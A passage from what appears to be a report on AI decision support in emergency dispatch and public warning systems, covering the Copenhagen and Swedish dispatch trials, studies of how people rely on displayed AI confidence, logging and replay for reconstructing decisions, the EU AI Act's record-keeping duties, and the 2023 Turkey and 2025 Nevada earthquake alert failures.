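The 17.8% is an average over all alerts, including those where the dispatcher already suspected an arrest. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert needs to know how often disputed alerts are right, and the trial's counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 4,283 false alarms among the randomised calls, 1,519 received less than the full cardiac arrest response. The other 2,764 had apparently received the full response already, so following the alert would not have changed what the dispatcher sent. Dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the 654 arrests, 22 with the alert on screen and 32 with it suppressed. If those 54 patients also received a lesser response, following every alert would have changed the response to 1,573 calls, of which 54, or about 3%, were arrests.

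A dispatcher who overrode an alert because of what the caller said was therefore usually right, but a service might still want every alert followed. That would have meant about 28 needless full responses for each additional arrest recognised. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatches with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Zicari and colleagues cite evidence that each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%, so a service with ambulances to spare might accept the needless responses. A service short of ambulances might not, because another patient could be waiting for the one it sends. Managers should make that choice in advance and write it down, because a dispatcher in the middle of a call is badly placed to make it.

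According to Zicari and colleagues, dispatchers who saw the alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking takes a few seconds and uses far fewer resources than sending an ambulance, so even a 3% chance of cardiac arrest seems enough to justify it. A decision not to send a physician is also much easier to defend if the dispatcher asked again and got a clear answer. Blomberg and colleagues describe the instructions differently, as a choice between ignoring the alert and sending the full response at once. An inquest would have to establish which version the dispatcher had been taught.

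The dispatchers' experience gave them little reason to trust the alerts. Each of the roughly 65 dispatchers would have seen about 40 alerts over the 16 months, 33 of them false. Dispatchers missed an arrest despite a correct displayed alert on only 22 of the analysed calls, so at least 43 of the 65 would have had no such call. Those who did may never have learned that the alert was right, because ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found.

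### What the stored alerts could show

The Copenhagen team could analyse all this because a central database held the exact time of every alert, including those the dispatcher ignored or never saw, and the service recorded the calls. The researchers used patients' personal identification numbers to match the calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. Reviewers who did not know which group a call belonged to then went through the calls with correct alerts and noted when the dispatcher recognised the arrest and when resuscitation instructions began.

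The suppressed alerts were especially valuable because they showed how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest without seeing an alert. In the intervention group, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert on average. In the control group, they recognised it 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared, evidently from the conversation. Someone with only the intervention group's records could easily conclude that the alert had prompted the dispatchers. An ordinary emergency service shows all its alerts and has no such comparison, so an investigator there should be careful about inferring cause from the order of events in a log.

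Matching calls to the registry also revealed arrests for which the model raised no alert, about 166 of the 1,110.

The software failed to process 57,081 calls, so there was no model output to examine for them. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime was spread evenly over the day and between arrests and other calls, so it did not bias the comparison. But it would matter a great deal in a single case. If a call has no alert, either the score stayed low or the server was down, and an investigator can determine which only from a record of the downtime. The researchers also mention stored alert times but not stored scores, so it may be impossible to identify the calls that peaked just below the threshold.

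The records could not show why a dispatcher ignored an alert. Zicari and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses still to be tested, that dispatchers may have distrusted the software, grown tired of false alarms or found the alert easy to overlook. The alerts came with no explanation, so a dispatcher had nothing specific to weigh against the caller's words. The Copenhagen team also chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly to avoid losing their cooperation. This was probably sensible for a research project, but it means the trial's results don't show whether a few people ignored most of the alerts or everyone ignored some.

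The threshold is also poorly documented. The designers told Zicari and colleagues that they had favoured sensitivity because a missed cardiac arrest does more harm than a false alarm, but had tried to limit false alarms so that the system would not lose credibility. Zicari and colleagues could find no justification for the particular balance the designers chose.

### Whether showing confidence helps

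Dispatchers in Copenhagen saw alerts that didn't show how confident the model was. Presumably they would have used the alerts better if they could have told the strong ones from the weak ones. A Swedish trial has since tested this in live dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,245 occasions when an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. In the intervention group, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low.

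The colours reflected real differences in the model's accuracy. If dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have chosen the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, 78.5% of the time when confidence was high (red) and 67.4% when it was low (orange). But they followed red recommendations 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They apparently used the recommendations without considering the model's confidence.

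In a 2020 laboratory study by Zhang and colleagues, people trusted an AI more when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions were no more accurate, according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this to people also struggling with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. A low score is meant to make users rely on their own judgement, which helps little if their judgement fails on the same cases. This may have been a problem in Copenhagen, where the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients.

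People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score under the right conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct, and told them after each of 50 rounds whether it was. Among those given an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Other participants had an AI with reversed confidence, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong, and 44% of them never properly adapted. Dispatchers get far less practice. Zicari and colleagues estimate that each Copenhagen dispatcher handles 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year.

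Displayed confidence can also lead people to rely on a model too much. In a breast cancer experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence made clinicians trust the system less and take longer to diagnose. High confidence slightly but significantly worsened their performance, probably because they checked less. Time pressure may add to this. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a measure of how far participants moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. The experiment had only about 28 participants, but dispatchers also have to hurry on most emergency calls.

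Other professionals rarely change their answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They were better at resisting bad advice, keeping their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Confident people seem particularly hard to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of accepting a conflicting recommendation.

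*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes ten that described clinicians relying on AI too much or looking to it for confirmation, and others that described clinicians dismissing alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after people saw the AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. Dispatchers using a system whose alerts are wrong four times out of five by design would see such mistakes in their first week or two of alerts.

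Some evidence suggests that better displays can improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when researchers calibrated the scores and then adjusted them for the way people misperceive probabilities. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering experiment, AI confidence only weakly predicted whether people changed their answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A banner that quoted the caller's "he's turned blue" might likewise help dispatchers more than one that showed 0.74, provided the score was really based on those words. Nobody seems to have tested this in a randomised dispatch trial.

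Showing dispatchers a score may also distort their later testimony. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays. A dispatcher who tells an inquest that they were "fairly sure" may be describing confidence that came partly from the score.

### Dispatch AI since the trial

The Copenhagen system went into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results appeared, and Seattle's fire department has since used software from the same company. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* that a later study of the system's errors found performance similar to the trial's, with a sensitivity of 84.5% and a positive predictive value of 17.1%. The arrests the system missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers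 who said the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. The wife who reports "snoring" at 03:12 is therefore a hard case for both the software and the call-taker.

The Swedish trial gives more reason to think dispatchers will use a model's advice. Dispatchers who saw the model's recommendation sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who didn't. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Dispatchers picked the recommended patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when it was hidden. The setting may explain much of the difference from Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to request the comparison when they had to choose a patient, whereas the Danish alert interrupted a conversation and was usually wrong.

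The benefit is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. They also suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the computer did not show the model's choice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns about bias.

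These two are the only randomised trials among the 18 studies of dispatch AI that Lee and colleagues found for January 2021 to August 2026. Most of the others tested models on old records, with mixed results. One model was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the dispatchers. Work on other conditions is at an earlier stage. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes its evaluation of a Norwegian model for stroke calls as exploratory. Language models have hardly been tested outside exercises. GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on which ambulance request was most urgent in 76.5% of written scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous.

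Eleven of the 18 studies developed a new model, and none of the eleven tested it on independent data or checked its calibration.

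## What logs must record for a decision to be reconstructed

An emergency service that kept the right records can examine how a dispatch model behaved on a particular call, even if nobody has tested the model independently. Logs designed for fixing software crashes may leave out most of what an inquest needs.

### Event logs, error logs and silent failures

An error log records faults such as server timeouts and corrupt audio files, but it misses silent failures. Suppose the model gives a cardiac arrest a score of 0.02. The software runs normally, no alert appears, and the call-taker sends an ambulance for a faint. Because no software error occurred, only an event log could include the call.

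ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the AI logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value or condition and the correct one. Failing to raise an alert during a real cardiac arrest is an error by that definition, but the software can't log it as one at the time because nobody knows during the call that it is an arrest. The software can only log the score and that it raised no alert, so that someone can find the miss later. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) takes this approach in a safety system for small language models, which records its decisions to let requests through as well as its decisions to block them.

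CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. A centre could therefore log every call for which the model should have produced a score but didn't. These entries would also give investigators the record of downtime they need when a call has no alert. They would not help with the arrest scored 0.02, because no alert was expected at that score.

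Finding that arrest takes outcome linkage, which could work like this:

1. The dispatch software gives the call a number and copies it to the ambulance job.
2. The crew's patient record carries the same number.
3. The hospital, or a disease registry, matches the patient record to a diagnosis, using a national identification number if there is one and otherwise a name, date of birth and time.
4. The centre gets the diagnosis back with the call number and compares it with the logged scores.

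A link can fail at any of these points, and failures that affect some calls more than others distort the results. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 arrests produced an alert. Suppose the hospital data can be linked to all 80 of those but to only 10 of the 20 missed arrests, perhaps because crews recorded the others as deaths of unknown cause. The centre would calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of the true 80%. Listening to a random sample of calls is a poor substitute for linking records, because a sample of 500 from the 9,722 calls without an alert would contain about one of the 20 missed arrests.

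### A record for one dispatch decision

ISO/IEC's draft describes a log entry as typically a mix of metadata, such as the time and the source, and the data themselves. Its examples of events include an inference, when the model produces an output, and a user override. A full record of the imagined 03:12 call would combine several such entries:

| Field | Entry for the 03:12 call | Question nobody can answer without it |
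|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Call number, ambulance job number | Which patient does this entry concern? |
| Input, or a reference to it | Audio file, and the transcript as it stood at 48 seconds | Did the model receive the words the caller said? |
| Model and software versions | Version numbers of the transcriber, model and dispatch program | Which system should an investigator test? |
| Settings | Language, scoring formula, length of audio analysed | Did a changed setting produce the result? |
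| Scores with times | 0.41 at 20 seconds, 0.74 at 48 seconds | How early did the system point to an arrest? |
| Alert threshold | 0.70, with the date and author of the last change | Should this score have triggered an alert? |
| Screen display | Banner visible from 48 to 57 seconds | Could the call-taker have seen the alert? |
| Person's response | Coded as a faint at 55 seconds, banner neither opened nor dismissed | Did the call-taker reject the alert or never deal with it? |
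| Later changes | Priority raised at 125 seconds, earlier value kept | What priority did the ambulance have when it set out? |
| Synchronised times | Each clock's difference from a common reference | Did the alert come before the call-taker chose the code? |

The transcript needs a timestamp because live transcription software often revises earlier text as more audio arrives. If the log kept only the final version, it might include a correctly transcribed "not" that the model never received.

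A log must record each change as a new entry. If the call-taker's correction overwrites the original priority, the database will show a top-priority call, and an investigator could conclude that the ambulance had set out at top priority.

Even small clock differences can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the AI server's clock is 15 seconds ahead of the dispatch computer's, which is correct. The alert appears at 03:12:48, but the server stamps it 03:13:03. The call-taker codes the call as a faint at 03:12:55. The logs would place the alert eight seconds after the coding, although it came seven seconds before. Where a system uses timestamps, ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify their accuracy. It also recommends a way to establish the time zone when a timestamp leaves it out.

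The person's response is probably the easiest field to neglect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together in high-risk settings. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in human oversight. For a dispatch centre, recording "no response" as a separate value seems safer than requiring call-takers to click "accept" or "reject" on every alert. A required click could help an investigator tell a rejected alert from an unnoticed one, but when more than four in five alerts are false, as in Copenhagen, people may soon click without reading, and an unread alert could then look like a considered rejection in the log.

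### Replaying a decision

With a good record, an investigator can use replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the same system, or a changed one, to see what it outputs. For the 03:12 call, this would involve four steps:

1. Load the versions and settings in use that night on a computer that cannot send a real ambulance.
2. Feed in the recorded audio at its original speed and check that the score again reaches 0.74 after 48 seconds.
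3. Change one thing, such as correcting "he's now waking up" to "he's not waking up", and run the call again.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

If the unchanged replay doesn't reproduce the logged scores, any difference after the correction may be unrelated to the corrected word. Questions about the threshold don't require a replay, because the stored scores already show when the model's score would have crossed a different threshold. A replay can't show what the call-taker would have done with an earlier alert.

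Model updates are the most obvious obstacle to reconstructing a decision. A provider that replaces its model every few months has to keep each old version together with the software around it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes that providers of high-risk AI record, among other things, the versions of the model and its supporting software and the type of processor. A model may not reproduce a score exactly if the processor or software changes. The difference would usually be too small to matter, but it would matter if the threshold was 0.70 and a score that was originally 0.701 came out as 0.699 in the replay.

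Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose the most likely word, which should produce the same text every time. Mahale cites a 2025 experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that ran one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token (a word or part of a word). They differed because the server grouped requests into batches depending on its workload, and the batch slightly affected the calculations. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were the same.

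Without such software, an investigator can run the replay many times and report how often each result occurs. If 60 out of 100 unchanged replays recommend the top priority, the recommendation on the night was partly due to chance. The 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so if correcting one word raises it to 65%, the word may have made no difference. Mahale proposes first measuring how much the results of unchanged replays vary, then reporting no effect smaller than that variation.

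Lost inputs are harder to compensate for. A centre may have kept the transcript but deleted the audio, so an investigator can test the model but not the transcriber. The system may also have used information that has since changed, such as ambulance positions or earlier calls from the same address. An investigator who reran the system with current information would be testing a different situation. Mahale's list requires a copy of any outside information a tool read, with the time it was read.

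The records may also be spread over several companies. The provider might run the model on its own servers, a telephone company might hold the audio, and the ambulance service might receive only the final score. Mahale suggests that all of them store a common identifier and that the documentation name who holds which part. The ambulance service also needs a contractual right to a replay, agreed before an incident. If the provider runs the replay alone, the company with the most to lose controls the test, so an outside expert should at least be able to watch it and choose the inputs.

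### Systems with several models or tools

Copenhagen's system had two automated steps, a transcriber and a classifier. A more complex system might also look up earlier calls from the address, summarise the caller's answers with a language model, and recommend which vehicles to send. Even if its log recorded every step in order, with each input and output, an investigator might still be unable to tell which step determined the result, because an irrelevant lookup and a decisive one leave the same kind of entry.

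Mahale studied this problem on an artificial chain of four steps, whose real causes are known because Mahale built it. Each step outputs 0 or 1. Steps A, B and C are coin tosses, and A and C affect nothing. Step D copies B's output with a probability of 90% and otherwise reverses it. With $b$ and $d$ for the outputs of B and D, the outcome is

$$y = 0.5b + 0.5d$$

In the recorded run, B and D both output 1, so the outcome is 1. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws its output at random, lets the later steps run again, and compares the average outcome with the recorded one. The result depends on whether the later steps make new random draws or reuse those from the recorded run:

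| Step | Real role | Effect with new draws | Effect with recorded draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| C | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| D | Carries out the result | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When a replay uses new random draws, the irrelevant step A seems exactly as influential as the decisive step B. This is because repeating A also means tossing B's coin again, and the method attributes the resulting change to A. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more replays would not help. When the replay uses the recorded draws, A and C correctly show no effect.

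However, the recorded draws can also make a decisive step look irrelevant. In about one run in ten, D reverses B. Changing B from 1 to 0 then changes D from 0 to 1, and the outcome stays at 0.5. B's measured effect is zero, even though the outcome would have changed if D had stayed fixed. On this chain, the effects cancel exactly only when B and D carry equal weight, but an investigator still can't dismiss a step just because its effect in a single case was zero.

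Steps that always give the same output have to be investigated differently. The fixed-rule program in the 03:12 call would assign second priority to a faint every time it ran, so redrawing its output would show no effect even though its rule set the priority. An investigator would have to read the rule, or force a different output and see what changes.

People can also mean different things by the step that "caused" an outcome. Mahale compared the method with an earlier rule by Jaineet Shah, which picks the latest step with a measurable effect. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule picked D every time, while B had the largest effect with recorded draws in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became inevitable at D, but B's own output made the difference. In a dispatch case, B might be a lookup that returned the wrong patient's history and D the program that acted on it. An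 expert witness who names either as the cause should say which sense they mean, especially if different companies supplied the lookup and the program.

None of this has been tested on a real dispatch system. Mahale published a detailed plan for an experiment on a live system but had no such system to run it on, so nobody knows how often these errors would mislead an actual investigation. Some separate evidence suggests that the links between steps matter. When Zhou and colleagues stopped passing evidence gathered earlier to their system's final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although all the safeguards were still in place. A log should therefore include what each step received from the others. To reuse the recorded draws, investigators also need a stored key from which the software can regenerate each one. According to Mahale, this adds no overhead if engineers build it in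 from the start, but they can't add it afterwards.

### Hash chains and altered entries

After a death, someone with access to the log might be tempted to change it. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function, $H$, turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a different string, and finding other data with the same string is practically impossible. The software calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

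$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{record}_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the two pieces end to end. Suppose entry 214 contains a score of 0.74, and someone later changes it to 0.64. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets a result that differs from the stored $h_{214}$. Replacing $h_{214}$ as well would break the match at entry 215, so the person would have to replace every later hash in the log too.

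Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. Deleting the final entries is even simpler, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Both kinds of tampering become detectable if another organisation holds a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. A centre could send these to a neighbouring service every hour, though entries made since the last copy would be unprotected until the next one.

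Mahale's list requires the full inputs and outputs of each step or their hashes, with the content still retrievable, because otherwise nobody could disprove a reconstruction put together afterwards. But a hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the transcriber wrote "now" for "not", the chain protects the wrong word. It also doesn't show that the software never logged the banner.

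### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record for these purposes. Mahale notes that the Act sets a minimum log content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 doesn't expressly require an emergency dispatch system to log its scores, its threshold or what appeared on the screen.

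According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Inquests and lawsuits often start later than that, so a provider of a dispatch system would find it hard to argue that six months suits its purpose. Mahale contrasts the retention period for logs with that for technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. A court could therefore have documents showing how the system was built but no record of what it did on the call.

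The Act's logging duties apply to dispatch systems only from December 2027. According to Mahale, a duty to investigate serious incidents and a right to an explanation of certain decisions have applied since August 2026, which leaves sixteen months in which nobody has to keep the records that both would rely on. How much this gap matters is debatable, because the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the two provisions may not affect dispatch systems before December 2027.

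Technical standards could supply the missing detail. However, in its formal request for a logging standard, the Commission mainly tells the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. Mahale observes that the request therefore refers back to the law, which leaves the content to the standard. Two texts are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, which provides the technical basis, and CEN's prEN 18229-1, which connects it to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026 and that CEN's draft had gone out for comment. In its project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN already calls the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists its European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 in May 2027.

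Companies that follow a European standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first standard cited under the Act, in October 2026, concerns quality management.

Under ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, organisations choose which events to log according to risk. Their documentation must justify the criteria and specify what happens if, for example, the log's memory overflows. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. This is a good reason to review the list of events after the first few months, and CEN's draft has a section on reassessing it continually.

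CEN's definition of traceability is too narrow for an inquest. It says the logs required by Article 12 should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. The system in the 03:12 call could pass that test, because the right version was doing the job it was sold for, but the log might still not show whether the banner was visible. CEN is stricter about retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A missed cardiac arrest would seem to qualify, but the harm may never be discovered unless someone links the calls to their outcomes.

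### Retention and callers' privacy

Emergency calls contain names, addresses, medical details and the voices of people in distress. Many concern someone who did not choose to call. Article 19 allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum, and ISO/IEC's draft mentions limiting what a log contains and removing details that identify people. But a centre that removes every identifier can no longer link a call to its outcome.

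A compromise is possible because some fields are much more sensitive than others. Scores, thresholds, version numbers and screen events reveal little about the caller and take up almost no space. One score per second for a three-minute call is 180 numbers. A centre could delete the audio much sooner than these fields, which it could keep for several years under the call number. The list that connects call numbers to patients could be in a separate system that few people can open.

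Once the audio is deleted, nobody can check the transcript or replay the whole call. The centre should link the outcomes before deleting any audio, and keep the audio for missed emergencies and for calls that led to a complaint or an incident report. It also needs the audio from a random sample of other calls. If it kept only the calls that ended badly, it could not test whether a corrected transcriber or a new model would cause more false alarms.

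A hash chain stays intact after such deletions if each log entry contains a hash of the audio file instead of the audio itself. Hashing short fields is riskier, because anyone can work out which of five priority codes was hashed by hashing all five. The software should therefore add a secret random string to the code before hashing it, and delete that string when it deletes the code.

The logs also record what staff do. A file of every alert a call-taker ignored could help an inquest, but a manager could also use it to rank employees. A service that wants honest entries from its call-takers should decide in advance who may look up one person's responses, and for what purpose.

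## Three public warning failures and what their records showed

Public warnings are easier to study than dispatch decisions because anyone can compare a warning with the disaster, while outsiders rarely see a dispatch centre's logs. Three warning failures between 2023 and 2025 left enough records to trace the decisions at least partly. Google's phone-based system underestimated a huge earthquake in Turkey, the US system ShakeAlert announced an earthquake that never happened, and an evacuation warning for one fire went to all of Los Angeles County. Public descriptions suggest that all three systems were conventional software rather than learned models.

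### Turkey, February 2023

The motion sensor that rotates an Android phone's screen can also detect an earthquake's first wave, which travels faster than the more damaging second wave. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that a phone that is lying still when it detects the first wave sends a signal and its rough location to Google. Google's servers combine signals from many phones to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and try to warn people before the second wave arrives. According to Physics World, the software declares an earthquake once a possible source fits the data with high enough confidence, then estimates the magnitude from the waves' arrival times and strength.

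The estimated magnitude affects who gets an alert and which kind. A "Be Aware" alert, for light shaking, is an ordinary notification. A "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, when many people were asleep. Google's system detected it but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. The system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, its highest level, and sent the lower-level Be Aware alert to half a million people. Ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, which would have given them up to 35 seconds to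 find safety. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day, sending Take Action alerts to only 8,158 phones and Be Aware alerts to nearly four million. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

Large earthquakes are hard for any warning system because the warning has to go out before the earthquake has reached its final size, as *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) points out. ShakeAlert, which uses purpose-built seismometers, initially estimated magnitude 5.6 for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California in December 2024, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. That estimate was 1.4 too low, while Google's estimates for the Turkish earthquake were too low by about 3. The use of phones doesn't fully explain the difference, because a separate smartphone system, Earthquake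 Network, gave some users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same Turkish earthquake.

### What the rerun proves

Google's researchers later revised the algorithm and reran the first earthquake in a simulation. The revised version produced 10 million top-level alerts and 67 million lower-level ones.

If the simulation used the signals that phones sent that night, it shows that those signals contained enough information to recognise a very large earthquake and that the software misinterpreted them. In the journal *Science*, Google's researchers similarly blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms".

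The rerun is much weaker evidence about the next large earthquake. The researchers already knew that the right answer was 7.8, so they could have adjusted the algorithm until it came close. Even a useless change, such as adding 3 to every estimate, could pass this test by turning 4.8 into 7.8, but it would also report minor tremors as major earthquakes. In a better test, the researchers would finalize the new version first, then run it on large earthquakes not used in the adjustments, and on small earthquakes and quiet days to count false alarms. The figure of 10 million doesn't show whether Google did any of this, or how many alerts would have reached people before the shaking.

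Large earthquakes are rare, which makes such a test difficult for everyone. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, ran one of ShakeAlert's algorithms on recordings of the same Turkish earthquakes and allowed for delays in delivering alerts. They warn that such events are too rare for anyone to be sure how well early warning will perform. Engineers can also test with synthetic earthquakes. Smith, Graves and McGuire (2026), in *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*, describe new ones for ShakeAlert, which has a dedicated platform for testing proposed changes. Engineers can make as many of these as they like, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated shaking is.

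Stogaitis reports that the median absolute error of the first magnitude estimate from Google's system fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. But a median doesn't depend on how large the largest errors are. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 earthquakes are very large and that the system underestimates each of them by 3. If it underestimated them by only 0.3, the median error would be the same and the mean error would be just 0.027 lower. The median can therefore halve because the system has improved on moderate earthquakes, with no improvement on the rare ones that kill the most people.

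Stogaitis describes three successful warnings, for earthquakes of magnitude 5.7, 6.2 and 6.7. When the 6.2 earthquake struck Turkey in April 2025, the system issued its first alert after eight seconds and delivered more than 11 million alerts. This is good evidence that it can warn people on a large scale. However, the system misjudged the size of the 2023 earthquake, which released about 250 times as much energy as the 6.2 earthquake.

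User feedback has a similar gap. More than 1.5 million people answered Google's survey, and 85% of them found the alerts "very helpful". But the survey was part of the alert, so it could not reach someone who slept through the first minute of the 2023 earthquake because no alert came.

### Google's assurance and its later publication

In 2023, BBC reporters spent months looking for people who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake, originally to show how well the technology worked. They found nobody. With 469 alerts for ten million people, only about one person in 21,000 could have received one. After an investigation that year, Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well". According to 9to5Google, Google was "confident" it had worked correctly.

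The details came out in July 2025, more than 29 months after the earthquake, when *Science* published the researchers' paper. Counting alerts is much quicker than working out why an algorithm failed and getting a paper through a journal. If Google's logs held the figure of 469 in 2023, Google could have published it then and explained the cause later. No public evidence shows what Google knew when it gave its assurance, so it is unclear whether the company withheld the figure or had not looked for it.

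In the post that accompanied the paper, Stogaitis doesn't discuss the failure but gives 7.8 as the largest magnitude among the earthquakes the system has detected, presumably counting the Turkish one. The system did detect that earthquake but estimated its magnitude poorly.

Google told the BBC that every warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large earthquakes, and that its own is meant to supplement national systems. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines was frustrated that the information took so long. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some countries might decide they didn't need their own system because Google had one. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that a private company, not a civil protection authority, decides whether to send these warnings. That also affects accountability, because a government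 can demand an explanation from its own warning agency, while much of the questioning in this case came from journalists, who could not require Google to answer.

### Nevada, December 2025

The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, which has warned the public of earthquakes since October 2019. The system has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington and also uses data from neighbouring states (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Its algorithms apply conventional seismology to measurements of ground movement, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists the Nevada case.

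At 08:07:09 Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada. The alert reached phones as far away as San Francisco through the MyShake app, phone operating systems and Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US system for sending messages to every compatible phone in an area. USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later.

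The software produced a public summary five minutes after the alert (ShakeAlert, 2025). It lists the time of the first message, an initial and final magnitude of 5.9, and the number of stations behind the final message (five), but no confirmed location, depth or starting time. The equivalent summary for a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake in the same region (ShakeAlert, 2024) includes all three. It also shows that the first message went out about 16 seconds after the earthquake began and placed it 5.1 km from its true position.

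Missing details after five minutes don't prove that an earthquake was imaginary, since analysts may not have finished. The summary is useful because it recorded the system's output before anyone had a theory about the cause. It also shows that the rule for alerting phones worked as designed on a false estimate, since phones get a WEA message only if ShakeAlert's estimated magnitude reaches 5.0, and the estimate was 5.9.

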